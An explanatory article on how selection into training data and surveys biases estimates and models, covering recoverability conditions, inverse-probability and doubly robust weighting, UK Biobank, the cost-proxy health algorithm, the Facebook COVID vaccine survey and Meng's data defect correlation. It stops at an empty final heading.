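# How the origin and selection of training data bias machine learning, and how to detect and correct it

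## How cases enter a training set, and why it matters

Machine learning fits a formula, called a model, to recorded cases. Training adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. For a model that predicts loan default, each case is a past borrower. The inputs, written X, might be income, age and district, and the outcome, written Y, is whether the borrower defaulted. The developer then applies the model to people whose outcomes are still unknown. This works to the extent that the recorded cases resemble the new ones. If some process selected which cases were recorded, the model also fits the effects of that selection, and training has no step that separates them from the other patterns in the data.

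The target population is the set of all cases on which a model or an estimate has to be right, such as everyone who will apply for a loan next year. The sampling frame is the list or source from which cases can come, such as one bank's past customers. The selection indicator S equals 1 for each member of the target population that ended up in the data and 0 for each that did not. Selection bias is the error that arises because inclusion in the data is related to what the analyst wants to estimate or predict. Survey statisticians guard against it with a probability sample, which gives every member of the population a known, nonzero chance of selection, but most training sets are not collected this way.

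In a finished dataset every row has S = 1, so the rows alone hold almost no information about the filter. That information has to come from the data's provenance, the record of where the rows came from, who collected them, by what rule, and how they have been changed since. Collecting more rows doesn't make up for a missing record. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of a job-training programme in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. A million such reports would give a very precise estimate of average earnings, but the estimate would be too high.

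### Confounders, colliders and selection on the outcome

Two variables can move together without either affecting the other. Among schoolchildren, bigger feet go with a larger vocabulary, because older children have more of both. Age is here a confounder, a common cause of the two. No child has to be missing from the data for this to happen; the correlation is there in the whole population. (Models that read chest X-rays can pick up a correlation of this sort when hospitals differ both in their scanners and in how sick their patients are.)

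A collider is the reverse, a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it creates a correlation between them. In *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, Rohde and Hazlett (2023) ask readers to explain why taller players in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, are worse at free throws. The likely answer is that height and shooting skill both help a player get into the league, so a shorter man who got in probably shoots very well. Height and skill are then negatively correlated among players, even if they are unrelated among men in general.

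The same mechanism also causes bias in more serious settings. Rohde and Hazlett's main example is police records, which cover only encounters in which an officer made a stop. Both the race the officer perceives and unrecorded circumstances, such as how threatening the situation looked, may affect whether the officer makes a stop. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the recorded stops of minority civilians will include more unthreatening situations than those of white civilians. Comparing how often officers used force in the two groups would then understate the effect of race, even among people whom the police stopped. The comparison also leaves out any effect race has on the use of force by changing whether the officer makes a stop.

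Selection on the outcome is the simplest pattern to describe and the hardest to repair. A school that collects salaries at its twenty-year reunion hears mostly from graduates who have done well, because the others stay home or leave the question blank. Whether a salary appears in the data therefore depends on the salary itself. If that dependence remains after the analyst accounts for every recorded variable, statisticians call the values missing not at random.

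Confounding and selection bias need different remedies. Assigning a treatment by lottery removes confounding, because only the lottery then influences who gets it. But the lottery does not control who enters the study or who reports back afterwards, which is why Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, stress that randomised experiments cannot remove selection bias. In the study of the training programme, low earners would still be slower to return the form even if the organisers assigned places by lottery.

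### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose there are 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from district A, where 20% later default, and 500 from district B, where 40% do. The overall default rate is 30%. Before an analyst sees the records, one of two filters removes some of them. The district filter keeps everyone from A and a random fifth of those from B. The repayment filter keeps everyone who repaid and a random half of those who defaulted.

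| Defaults among recorded applicants | No filter | District filter | Repayment filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 450 (11.1%) |
| District B | 200 of 500 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Both | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 140 of 600 (23.3%) | 150 of 850 (17.6%) |

The district filter lowers the overall rate to 23.3% but leaves the rate within each district correct. Counting every recorded applicant from B five times restores the overall rate to 30%, with 100 + 5 × 40 = 300 defaults among 500 + 5 × 100 = 1,000 applicants. A model that takes the district as an input doesn't need this correction, because it predicts 20% in A and 40% in B with or without the filter. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same.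 The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term in 2000. Covariate shift is one of the mildest effects of selection, provided that the model uses the variable that drove the selection.

The repayment filter also distorts the default rates within the districts, which appear as 11.1% in A and 25% in B. Weighting the districts back to their true sizes only moves the overall rate from 17.6% to 18.1%. No weighting by district can correct the rates within them, because it changes only how much each district counts. A better algorithm would not help either, because no one can tell from the records alone whether they were filtered. A town with 450 applicants in A, of whom 50 default, and 400 in B, of whom 100 default, would produce exactly the same records with no filter.

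The repayment filter does not change the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly two variables go together. Before the filter, the odds of default are 100 to 400 in A and 200 to 300 in B, so the odds in B are 2.67 times those in A. After it, they are 50 to 400 and 100 to 300, and the ratio is still 2.67 because halving the defaulters halves both odds. An analyst could still report correctly that B is the riskier district, and by what ratio of odds, but not how many people default in either. If the provenance of the data records that half the defaulters were removed, the analyst can also restore every figure in the table by counting each remaining defaulter twice.

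### When selected data are enough

The two filters illustrate a general rule. If Y is independent of S given X, meaning that among cases with the same inputs the outcome has no bearing on whether a case was recorded, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S = 1)

and a model can learn the left-hand side, the relation in the whole population, from the right-hand side, which is all it has. Under the district filter the condition holds with X as the district. Under the repayment filter it fails.

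It is easy to see that the condition is sufficient. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved the harder result that it is also necessary, so without outside data or further assumptions, P(Y | X) is recoverable only if the condition holds. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add S as another variable, with arrows from whatever influences inclusion. A quantity is recoverable if any two populations that fit the diagram and yield the same selected data must also agree on that quantity. They show that for every diagram in which the condition fails, two populations can fit the diagram and yield the same selected data but differ in P(Y | X), as the two towns above do. Bareinboim and Pearl had already worked out a more lenient condition for the odds ratio in 2012.

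The condition can be harder to read off a diagram than the loan table suggests. Suppose X is income, and older people both earn more and enter the data more often. If age has no other connection with default, P(Y | X) is recoverable. Now add an unrecorded trait, such as skill with money, that raises income and lowers the risk of default. Income is then a collider, because both age and skill affect it. Among people with the same income, the older ones will tend to have less of that skill, since age already accounts for part of what they earn. Entry into the data is therefore linked to default among people with the same income, and P(Y | X) is no longer recoverable, even though neither income nor default affects who gets recorded.

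Outside data can rescue some of these cases. Imagine that a credit bureau loses track of people who move away, and that movers default more often. In district B, 100 of the 500 applicants move and 80% of them default; of the 400 who stay, 30% do. The bureau keeps everyone who stayed and a quarter of the movers, so its records for B show 140 defaults among 425 people, or 32.9% where the truth is 40%. But the rates among movers and among stayers are each correct, and a municipal register can supply the share of applicants who moved. Then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. With C for the extra variable (here, moving), the formula is

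P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the population. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the formula is valid if Y is independent of S given X and C, and C is available in both the selected data and the population.

A causal question, such as what would happen to default if a policy raised everyone's income, demands more. The variables used for adjustment, Z, must now block every confounding route between X and Y as well as separate Y from S. When they do both, and any of them that X itself influences adds nothing further about Y, the effect of setting X to x is

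P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z)

where "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely observing that X equals x. Here the weights are P(z) rather than P(z | x), because an intervention sets X without regard to Z.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to make these results usable with the data people have. In *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, Hafer and Marx (2025) consider a bank that wants to know the effect of income on default. The bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, but it may know the income, job and spending of many others. An earlier method, which they credit to Boeken and colleagues, fits a regression of default on income and the other variables among borrowers, uses it to predict default for everyone, and then regresses those predictions on income. Hafer and Marx extend this method to cases with an unobserved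 confounder, such as financial literacy, whose influence the person's job is assumed to block. Without confounding, their estimator agrees with the older one and has lower variance. Both methods assume that default is independent of selection, given income and the extra variables. If loan officers rejected people who made a bad impression in the interview, and the impression was accurate, the method would fail without any sign of it.

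*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) examines experiments whose participants don't represent the population. It simulates a drug trial that recruits severely ill patients with probability 70% and mildly ill ones with probability 30%. Half of all patients are severely ill, so they make up 70% of the trial's participants. If the drug raised the recovery rate by 30 percentage points among the severely ill and by 10 among the mildly ill, the trial would show an average gain of 24 points, compared with 20 in the population. Researchers can correct this by calculating the trial's results separately for each level of severity and averaging them, weighted by each level's share of the population. The paper contributes a test for whether any variables need this adjustment and, if so, which ones. The test uses a diagram that places the actual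 world beside a hypothetical one in which the treatment differs.

When the outcome itself drives selection, the older answer in econometrics was to assume a shape for the data. James Heckman's two-step correction of 1979 relies on linear relations and normally distributed errors. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*. They prove that the average effect of a treatment in the whole population is identifiable from selected data for several common families of distributions, including the normal and the log-normal. This holds even when inclusion depends on the outcome, provided there is no unobserved confounding and every case has at least some minimum chance of inclusion. Roughly, the result holds for the normal family because the ratio between two bell curves with different means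 grows without limit in the tails, while a filter that keeps every kind of case with some minimum probability can distort the data only by a limited factor, so it cannot make one curve look like the other.

The theorem does not contradict the impossibility result, because that result made no assumptions about the shapes of distributions. But the theorem depends on the far tails, where data are scarcest, and it covers only continuous outcomes. Default is a yes-or-no outcome with no tail to examine, so the bias from the repayment filter still cannot be corrected. Qiu and colleagues also tested their estimators on health records from All of Us, a large American research cohort. They took the body mass index and diabetes status of 10,000 participants, generated an artificial outcome so that they knew the true effect, and applied a filter that left about 2,500. The estimators reduced the bias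 considerably but did not eliminate it, even though the artificial outcome was constructed to meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers suspect this is because some kinds of participant were very unlikely to have diabetes, which left few cases to compare.

The approach requires a causal diagram, which somebody has to draw. Algorithms can infer part of one from the correlations in a dataset, but *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that if all the data are selected, they carry no information about which variables are independent of S, so recoverability generally cannot be established from the inferred diagram alone. The inferred diagram can still provide some information about selection. For example, an arrowhead pointing at a variable rules that variable out as a cause of selection.

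Selection occasionally leaves a visible trace in the data. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, a study of how volunteering distorts genetic research, describes an example. In datasets that people must actively choose to join, gene variants outside the sex chromosomes are statistically associated with a person's sex, which no known biological mechanism could cause. Datasets that enrol people more passively do not show this association. The explanation is that the variants are related to willingness to take part, and that this relationship differs between men and women.

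### Weights and what they cost

The fivefold counting of district B is an instance of inverse probability weighting. Write p(X) for the probability that a case with inputs X enters the data, and n for the size of the target population. The estimate of the population average of Y is

μ_IPW = (1/n) Σ S_i Y_i / p(X_i)

Only recorded cases contribute, because S is 0 for the others, and each recorded case represents 1/p cases like it. The result is correct only if Y is independent of S given X and p is correct. Analysts rarely know p, so they usually estimate it by pooling the selected data with a representative source, such as a census, and fitting a model that predicts which source each record came from.

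A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, m(X), which predicts the outcome from the inputs:

μ_DR = (1/n) Σ [ m(X_i) + S_i (Y_i − m(X_i)) / p(X_i) ]

The doubly robust estimator averages the predictions, m, over the whole population and then corrects that average using the weighted errors among recorded cases. It is called doubly robust because it is consistent, meaning that it converges on the truth as data accumulate, if either m or the recording probabilities, p, are right. In the district filter example, suppose p is correct but m wrongly predicts a 10% default rate everywhere. The predictions average 10%. District A has 100 recorded defaults where m predicts 50, an error of 50. District B has 40 where m predicts 10, an error of 30, which counts five times because only a fifth of B was recorded. The weighted errors add 200 defaults per 1,000 applicants, or 20 percentage points, so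 the estimate is 30%. Now suppose m is right but the analyst believes that half of B was recorded instead of a fifth. The net error is zero in both districts, so the wrong weights have no effect and the estimate is again 30%, whereas weighting alone would have given 18%. With both mistakes together, the estimate is 21%.

Neither method helps against the repayment filter. If X is only the district, p is 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B, m is 11.1% in A and 25% in B, and both formulas return 18.1%. "Doubly robust" means protected against a poor model of either p or m, but not against selection on something that X leaves out.

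Both formulas divide by p, so they require overlap: every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of entering the data, that is, p(X) > 0 for every X that occurs. If the bank had recorded nobody from B, there would be no records from B to reweight. Anything outside the sampling frame has p = 0 by definition, so researchers must either collect new data or narrow the claim to a smaller population.

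Even when overlap holds, small values of p make estimates less precise. If one kind of person has a 1% chance of inclusion, each one included counts a hundred times, so chance details of a few people's lives can change the estimate a lot. A common measure of this problem is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each case's weight. Under the district filter it is 1,000² / (500 × 1² + 100 × 5²), or about 333, so the 600 recorded applicants give an estimate roughly as precise as 333 drawn at random would.

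UK Biobank, a medical database behind more than 3,200 published papers, shows all this at full scale. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers with census records of the people eligible for an invitation. They did not try to represent the rest of Britain, where the chance of inclusion was zero. Among the eligible, 9.3% reported poor health, against 4.4% of the volunteers. Selection also distorted correlations, because health, education and age all influence volunteering, which makes participation a collider. People born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to in the Biobank.

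Van Alten and colleagues estimated each volunteer's probability of taking part from about ten characteristics recorded in both sources, along with their pairwise combinations. Weighting volunteers by the inverse of that probability removed 87% of the bias on average in one set of associations and 78% in another, but the variables in those associations had also been used to make the weights. When the researchers left out the two variables in each association and re-estimated the weights, the reduction was about 69%, which is probably a better guide to how well the weights work for things a census does not record. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size to 32% of the original, from 491,000 people to roughly 157,000. It changed some results substantially. People who took no exercise had 1.34 times the death rate of the most active before weighting and 2.03 times after. The researchers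 warn that adding the same characteristics to the regression as control variables is not a substitute for weighting, because those characteristics can themselves be colliders.

Biobank is a favourable case because there is a good census to compare it against. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested more broadly whether recorded variables account for the differences between populations. They used 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their prediction intervals contained the actual result less often than they should have, so covariate shift did not explain all of the difference between sites, even though the laboratories had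 tried to run identical experiments. They cite an earlier study of welfare-to-work programmes, which found that changes in the recorded characteristics explained under 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

Jin and colleagues found that, on a suitably standardised scale, the unexplained shift was usually smaller than the shift in the recorded characteristics, so an analyst can use the observed shift as a rough bound on the unexplained one when deciding how much to widen the interval. They limit this to settings where the differences come from many small chance effects. It would not apply where one study recruits students and another only the middle-aged, and a training set scraped from a convenient source looks more like that case.

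### Complete records of the wrong thing

A dataset that contains every case can still mislead if it records the wrong thing about each one. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

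Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained a widely used product's inputs and risk scores, along with patients' eventual outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

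The software did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted patients' medical costs for the next year. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have about the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median). But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill they were. The study attributes the cost gap to obstacles to getting care, including transport, work and child care, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it.

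Reweighting patients would not have corrected this error, because weights change how much each pair (X, Y) counts, and the error is in Y, the recorded cost. The hospital had costs on file for both Black and White patients, so there was no missing group for weights to compensate for. If the developer had counted every Black patient ten times, the model would have fitted Black patients' costs more closely, but those costs would still have been $1,801 too low as a measure of illness.

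Changing the label reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models were about equally good at finding patients who would turn out expensive or ill, which helps to explain why nobody had noticed the bias. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis in its own data on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health, while keeping the same sample and predictors, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

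Ordinary checks are poor at catching a bad proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity test, since cost is well measured and does predict the use of care. Finding the fault required measuring illness itself and comparing the result with cost. Such a comparison need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing candidate labels and applies it to the same three labels, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

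Cost is still used as a label. Since December 2024, UCLA Health, the University of California, Los Angeles hospital system, has run a care-management programme for patients in one type of Medicare plan, the public insurance for older Americans. It enrols those with the highest predicted costs and is evaluating the practice with a randomised trial. The programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care, so ranking patients by predicted cost may be sensible, but it would be a worse way to find those who are most ill.

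## The Facebook vaccine survey: a very large sample with a large error

In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also compiling the number of doses that states had given. Survey researchers seldom have such a count to check their results against. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used the CDC's count to measure each survey's error.

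Facebook and the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest of the three. Each day Facebook showed an advertisement to a random sample of its active adult users, as Nguyen, Yardi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*. The advertisement linked to a questionnaire run by the university. Facebook never saw the answers, but it calculated a weight for each respondent from its own data about users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted a random sample of households by text message and email. Axios–Ipsos, a poll by a news outlet and a polling firm, questioned members of a standing panel. Ipsos recruits that panel by post and gives tablets and internet access to members who have no internet at home.

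| | Facebook survey | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Sampling frame | Active adult Facebook users | Households with a known email address or mobile number, about 81% of the Bureau's address list | Ipsos panel, drawn from a national address list |
| Weighting variables | Age, gender, state and unnamed user attributes | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income and, in some waves, party |
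| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The two surveys with the largest errors also reported the smallest margins of error. The 95% confidence intervals of Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Those of Household Pulse excluded it in almost every wave, and those of the Facebook survey were too narrow to see on a chart. The CDC figure is imperfect because states report late, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be between 14 and 20 points too high. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

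### Meng's identity

The explanation rests on a piece of algebra from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let f be the fraction of the population that the data record, and let E stand for an average over the whole population. The average of Y among recorded cases is the sum of S × Y divided by the sum of S, which equals E(SY) / E(S). Subtracting the true average, E(Y), gives

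error = [E(SY) − E(S) E(Y)] / E(S) = Cov(S, Y) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because S is always 0 or 1 and has mean f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between S and Y, and σ for the standard deviation of Y,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between whether a person's value is recorded and the value itself, across everyone in the population, including those who never answered. The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are true.

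We can check the formula on the thousand loan applicants from the previous section. The repayment filter kept 850 of them, so f is 0.85 and the middle factor is 0.42. With a true default rate of 30%, σ is 0.458. The correlation between being recorded and defaulting is −0.64. Multiplying the three factors gives −12.4 points, the difference between the 17.6% default rate in the filtered records and the true 30%.

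Meng also asked how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. Matching the mean squared errors of the two samples gives a bias-adjusted effective sample size of approximately

n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The 850 filtered loan records give an estimate of the overall default rate about as accurate as 14 random records would. (Kish's effective sample size does not account for bias.) Meng's own example is the 2016 presidential election. In a large election survey, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, responded with even that small a correlation, the resulting estimate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people (0.0101 × 40,000).

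The Facebook survey did worse. Its 250,000 weekly responses came from a population of about 255 million adults, so the middle factor is about 32, and σ was just under 0.5. An error of 17 points then implies a ρ of about 0.011 and an effective size of eight or nine, since a random sample of nine people would typically miss by about 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective size had already fallen below 10 in April.

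Random sampling works because it keeps ρ to around 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For American adults that is about 0.00006, so a correlation too weak to notice can still be a hundred times what random sampling would produce. The identity also implies that the fraction f matters much more than the raw number of responses. Meng began this work after an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey or administrative records covering 80% of a population. For American adults, the records would be more accurate than a 5% random sample only if their ρ were below about 0.0005, a twentieth of the Facebook survey's.

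### The same identity for a model's loss

Nothing in the derivation requires Y to be a survey answer. Meng states it for any function of the data, and one such function is a model's loss on a case, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the outcome. The average loss on the training set is a sample mean, so it differs from the average loss in the target population by the same product, with ρ now the correlation between being recorded and being hard to predict. (For a fitted model, part of that difference is ordinary overfitting, which would occur with a random sample too.)

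A model's predictions can be right even when its average loss is misleading. Under the district filter, a model that uses the district still predicts the right default rates in A and B. Its average squared error is 0.16 in A and 0.24 in B, which comes to 0.20 among all applicants but only 0.173 among the recorded ones, because the filter removed only people from B, where default is harder to predict. The model therefore looks more accurate than it is. Removing people from B at random does not change which prediction has the lowest loss in each district, so training still leads to the same predictions. But a model that had to give every applicant the same prediction would predict 23.3% instead of 30%. The repayment filter, by contrast, changes the best prediction within each district. Meng's identity cannot distinguish these situations, and Meng treats individual prediction as a separate,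 harder problem.

### Why weighting left the error in place

All three surveys used weights. The identity then keeps its form, but S is multiplied by the weight, and Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of responses. Weighting therefore helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to outweigh the lost precision. Household Pulse's weights varied so much that its 75,000 responses had a Kish effective sample size of about 16,000.

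The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race. Even after weighting, people without a four-year degree were underrepresented by almost 20 points, and Black and Asian adults made up only about half their share of the population. People without degrees were less often vaccinated, so underrepresenting them pushed the estimate up. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted on both education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

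Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weights. This added one point to its error, making the estimate 2 points too high. In the same period the Facebook survey was 11 points too high, so most of the difference between the surveys came from who had answered.

Some likely causes were missing from the data. Party allegiance and living in a rural area are related to vaccination, and probably to answering surveys. Neither of the large surveys recorded party. Census agencies are not allowed to ask about it, and there is no agreed population figure to weight to. The data also lacked people outside the sampling frame. Axios–Ipsos had 21 respondents in its March wave who had no internet of their own, and leaving them out raised its estimate by half a percentage point.

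The error also grew, from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, which could have happened even if each person's willingness to answer surveys stayed the same. Early in the year, vaccination depended largely on eligibility, but later it depended on whether people wanted the vaccine. If people who choose to be vaccinated are also more likely to answer surveys, ρ rises as choice replaces eligibility. Weights that were good enough in January could therefore be inadequate by May.

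### Levels, changes and comparisons

The survey team replied within months in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can judge a survey for every purpose. The data defect correlation, they said, concerns only estimates of a population average and does not measure how well a survey follows trends. They also objected that it makes no allowance for people who answer incorrectly. That is true, and Bradley and colleagues accept that their ρ includes any misreporting, which makes it a general index of quality. This objection affects the explanation of the 17-point error, but not its size.

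The argument about trends matters more, because the survey's stated aim was to compare places, groups and periods. Bradley and colleagues answered that the team had also published levels, and that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, although this improved to 0.78 by May. A follow-up post by the same researchers, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), extended the comparison to December and found that neither large survey tracked changes accurately. By then the error had gone from overstating the rise to understating it. In an Asharq Al-Awsat article, Reinhart defended the survey as fairly good at detecting local changes, but the article noted that the reported vaccination rate had lately hardly moved while the actual rate kept rising.

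*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) tested the defence by calculating a separate effective sample size for each quantity. Between February and May 2021, the Facebook survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination in the United States, 10,113 for the change from one week to the next, and about 2,000 for the gap between women and men. The survey estimated that gap at 5 points when it was really 7, so it got the direction right and the size roughly right.

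By these figures, Reinhart and Tibshirani were largely right about short-term changes, but the 10,113 makes the survey look somewhat better than it was. The survey's weekly change was typically wrong by 0.7 points, when vaccination was rising by three to four points a week. A random sample of 10,000 would have weekly errors of about the same size, but some would be too high and others too low, so they would mostly cancel out over a few months. The Facebook survey's errors mostly overstated the increase, and its overestimate grew from about 5 points to about 15 over 14 weeks. The survey could therefore show whether vaccination had sped up since the previous week, but it was a poor measure of the total increase since February.

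The same survey in India had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. Only 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, and about three-quarters of those users were men. After weighting, 66% of respondents were still male and 74% had been to college, compared with 13% of adults in the census. ρ was about half as large as in the United States, 0.004 against 0.008, but the error was larger because 25,000 people are a far smaller fraction of India's adults, which made the middle factor of the identity 224 instead of 34. The median effective size was 2 for levels and 1,922 for weekly changes. CVoter, a telephone poll with a random sample of about 2,700, was off by 14 points on average and had an effective size of 9. Only 55% of those it approached responded, and its weights evidently did not make up for the rest.

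Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the American estimates of vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count. They used Axios–Ipsos data to model how hesitancy falls as vaccination rises, and combined the model with the official vaccination rate. The median error shrank from 13 points to 1, but this is weak evidence that the correction works. The method uses the model's prediction for everyone who did not answer the Facebook survey, which is nearly everyone, and the benchmark came from the same model.

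### Adding a small random sample

The hesitancy estimate is one example of a broader remedy, which is to use a small probability sample to correct a large biased one. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen methods for estimating the share of people with means-tested public health insurance in each of 281 areas. They used 1.5 million census records from California, for which they knew the true shares. From these records they drew a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased one of about 74,000, and set the strength of the bias to match what researchers have measured in online opt-in polls. People's chance of entering the biased sample depended partly on their income relative to the poverty line, which the methods were not allowed to use.

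| | Mild bias | Typical bias | Severe bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the large sample's overall average, in points | −3.0 | −6.1 | −19.0 |
| Effective size of the large sample | 255 | 64 | 7 |
| Typical error per area, in points: | | | |
| Random sample alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both samples, weights based on age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Both samples, weights also based on the outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
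| Both samples, large one discounted if the two disagree | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

With ordinary weights, adding the large sample improved the estimates when the bias was mild but made them much worse when it was severe. Under severe bias, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 0.1% of cases. Adding the outcome to the weighting model improved the estimates at every level of bias, but under severe bias the intervals still contained the true value only 77% of the time.

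The repayment filter shows why this works. Suppose the bank follows up a random sample of all applicants and finds that the true odds of default are 30 to 70. The odds in its filtered records are 150 to 700, half as high, so defaulters must have been half as likely to be recorded as people who repaid, and the bank can correct for this. But the method requires someone to record the outcome in the random sample, and analysts often turn to a large convenient dataset because no random sample includes the outcome.

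When only the large sample contains the outcome, the random sample can still show what the population looks like. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data*, adapt the doubly robust estimate to this case. They average the predicted outcomes over the random sample, using its known sampling weights, and correct the result with the weighted prediction errors from the large sample. They prove that machine-learning methods can supply both the predictions and the inclusion probabilities if each model is tested on data it was not trained on and both converge fast enough. Using machine learning protects against choosing the wrong formula for either model, but not against selection on something the recorded variables don't capture.

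The method in the last row of the table is attractive because analysts rarely know how biased their large sample is. It fits the same regression to both samples and gives the large one less influence the more their coefficients differ. It gains less than weighting on the outcome does, but under severe bias it does no worse than the random sample alone.

### Random samples for training and testing models

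Survey statisticians have recently begun to apply the same discipline to machine learning. An algorithm can have small errors on individual cases and still give a biased total, because training does not require the errors to cancel out. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct this bias. The analyst takes a random sample of the population, splits it at random, trains on one part and measures the average error on the other, then repeats this over many splits. Each test part is a random sample of the cases outside the training part, so its average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error among everyone the survey did not reach. Subtracting this estimate from the predictions makes the estimated total unbiased for any algorithm, whether or not its assumptions hold. The guarantee covers only the total, so the prediction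 for any particular person may still be wrong.

AI evaluation has a similar problem, because grading a chatbot's answers is expensive and companies grade only some of them. The graded answers have often drawn a complaint or an automatic flag. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) simulated this with PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. In the simulation, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the graded sample, which biased the estimated satisfaction. Grading more responses narrowed the uncertainty intervals but did not reduce the bias, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often.

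Prediction-powered inference, a popular technique, does not solve this. It uses another model to grade every response, then corrects the average grade using the responses that people also graded. This has the same structure as a doubly robust estimate, with the automatic grader as the outcome model. If people mostly grade rejected responses, the automatic grader's errors on those are not typical of its errors elsewhere, so the correction is wrong.

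The same tools work well with a random sample. The researchers drew 932 of 9,324 benchmark questions at random and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task. Simple averages had a typical error of 8.2 points. Using data on how difficult each question had been for earlier models, and sharing information across related task types, cut this to 5.9 points. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. Random sampling requires no extra work on a benchmark, because the evaluator can choose the questions. For a deployed chatbot, it requires spending part of the grading budget on conversations that nobody has complained about.

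### Bounding the damage in medical models

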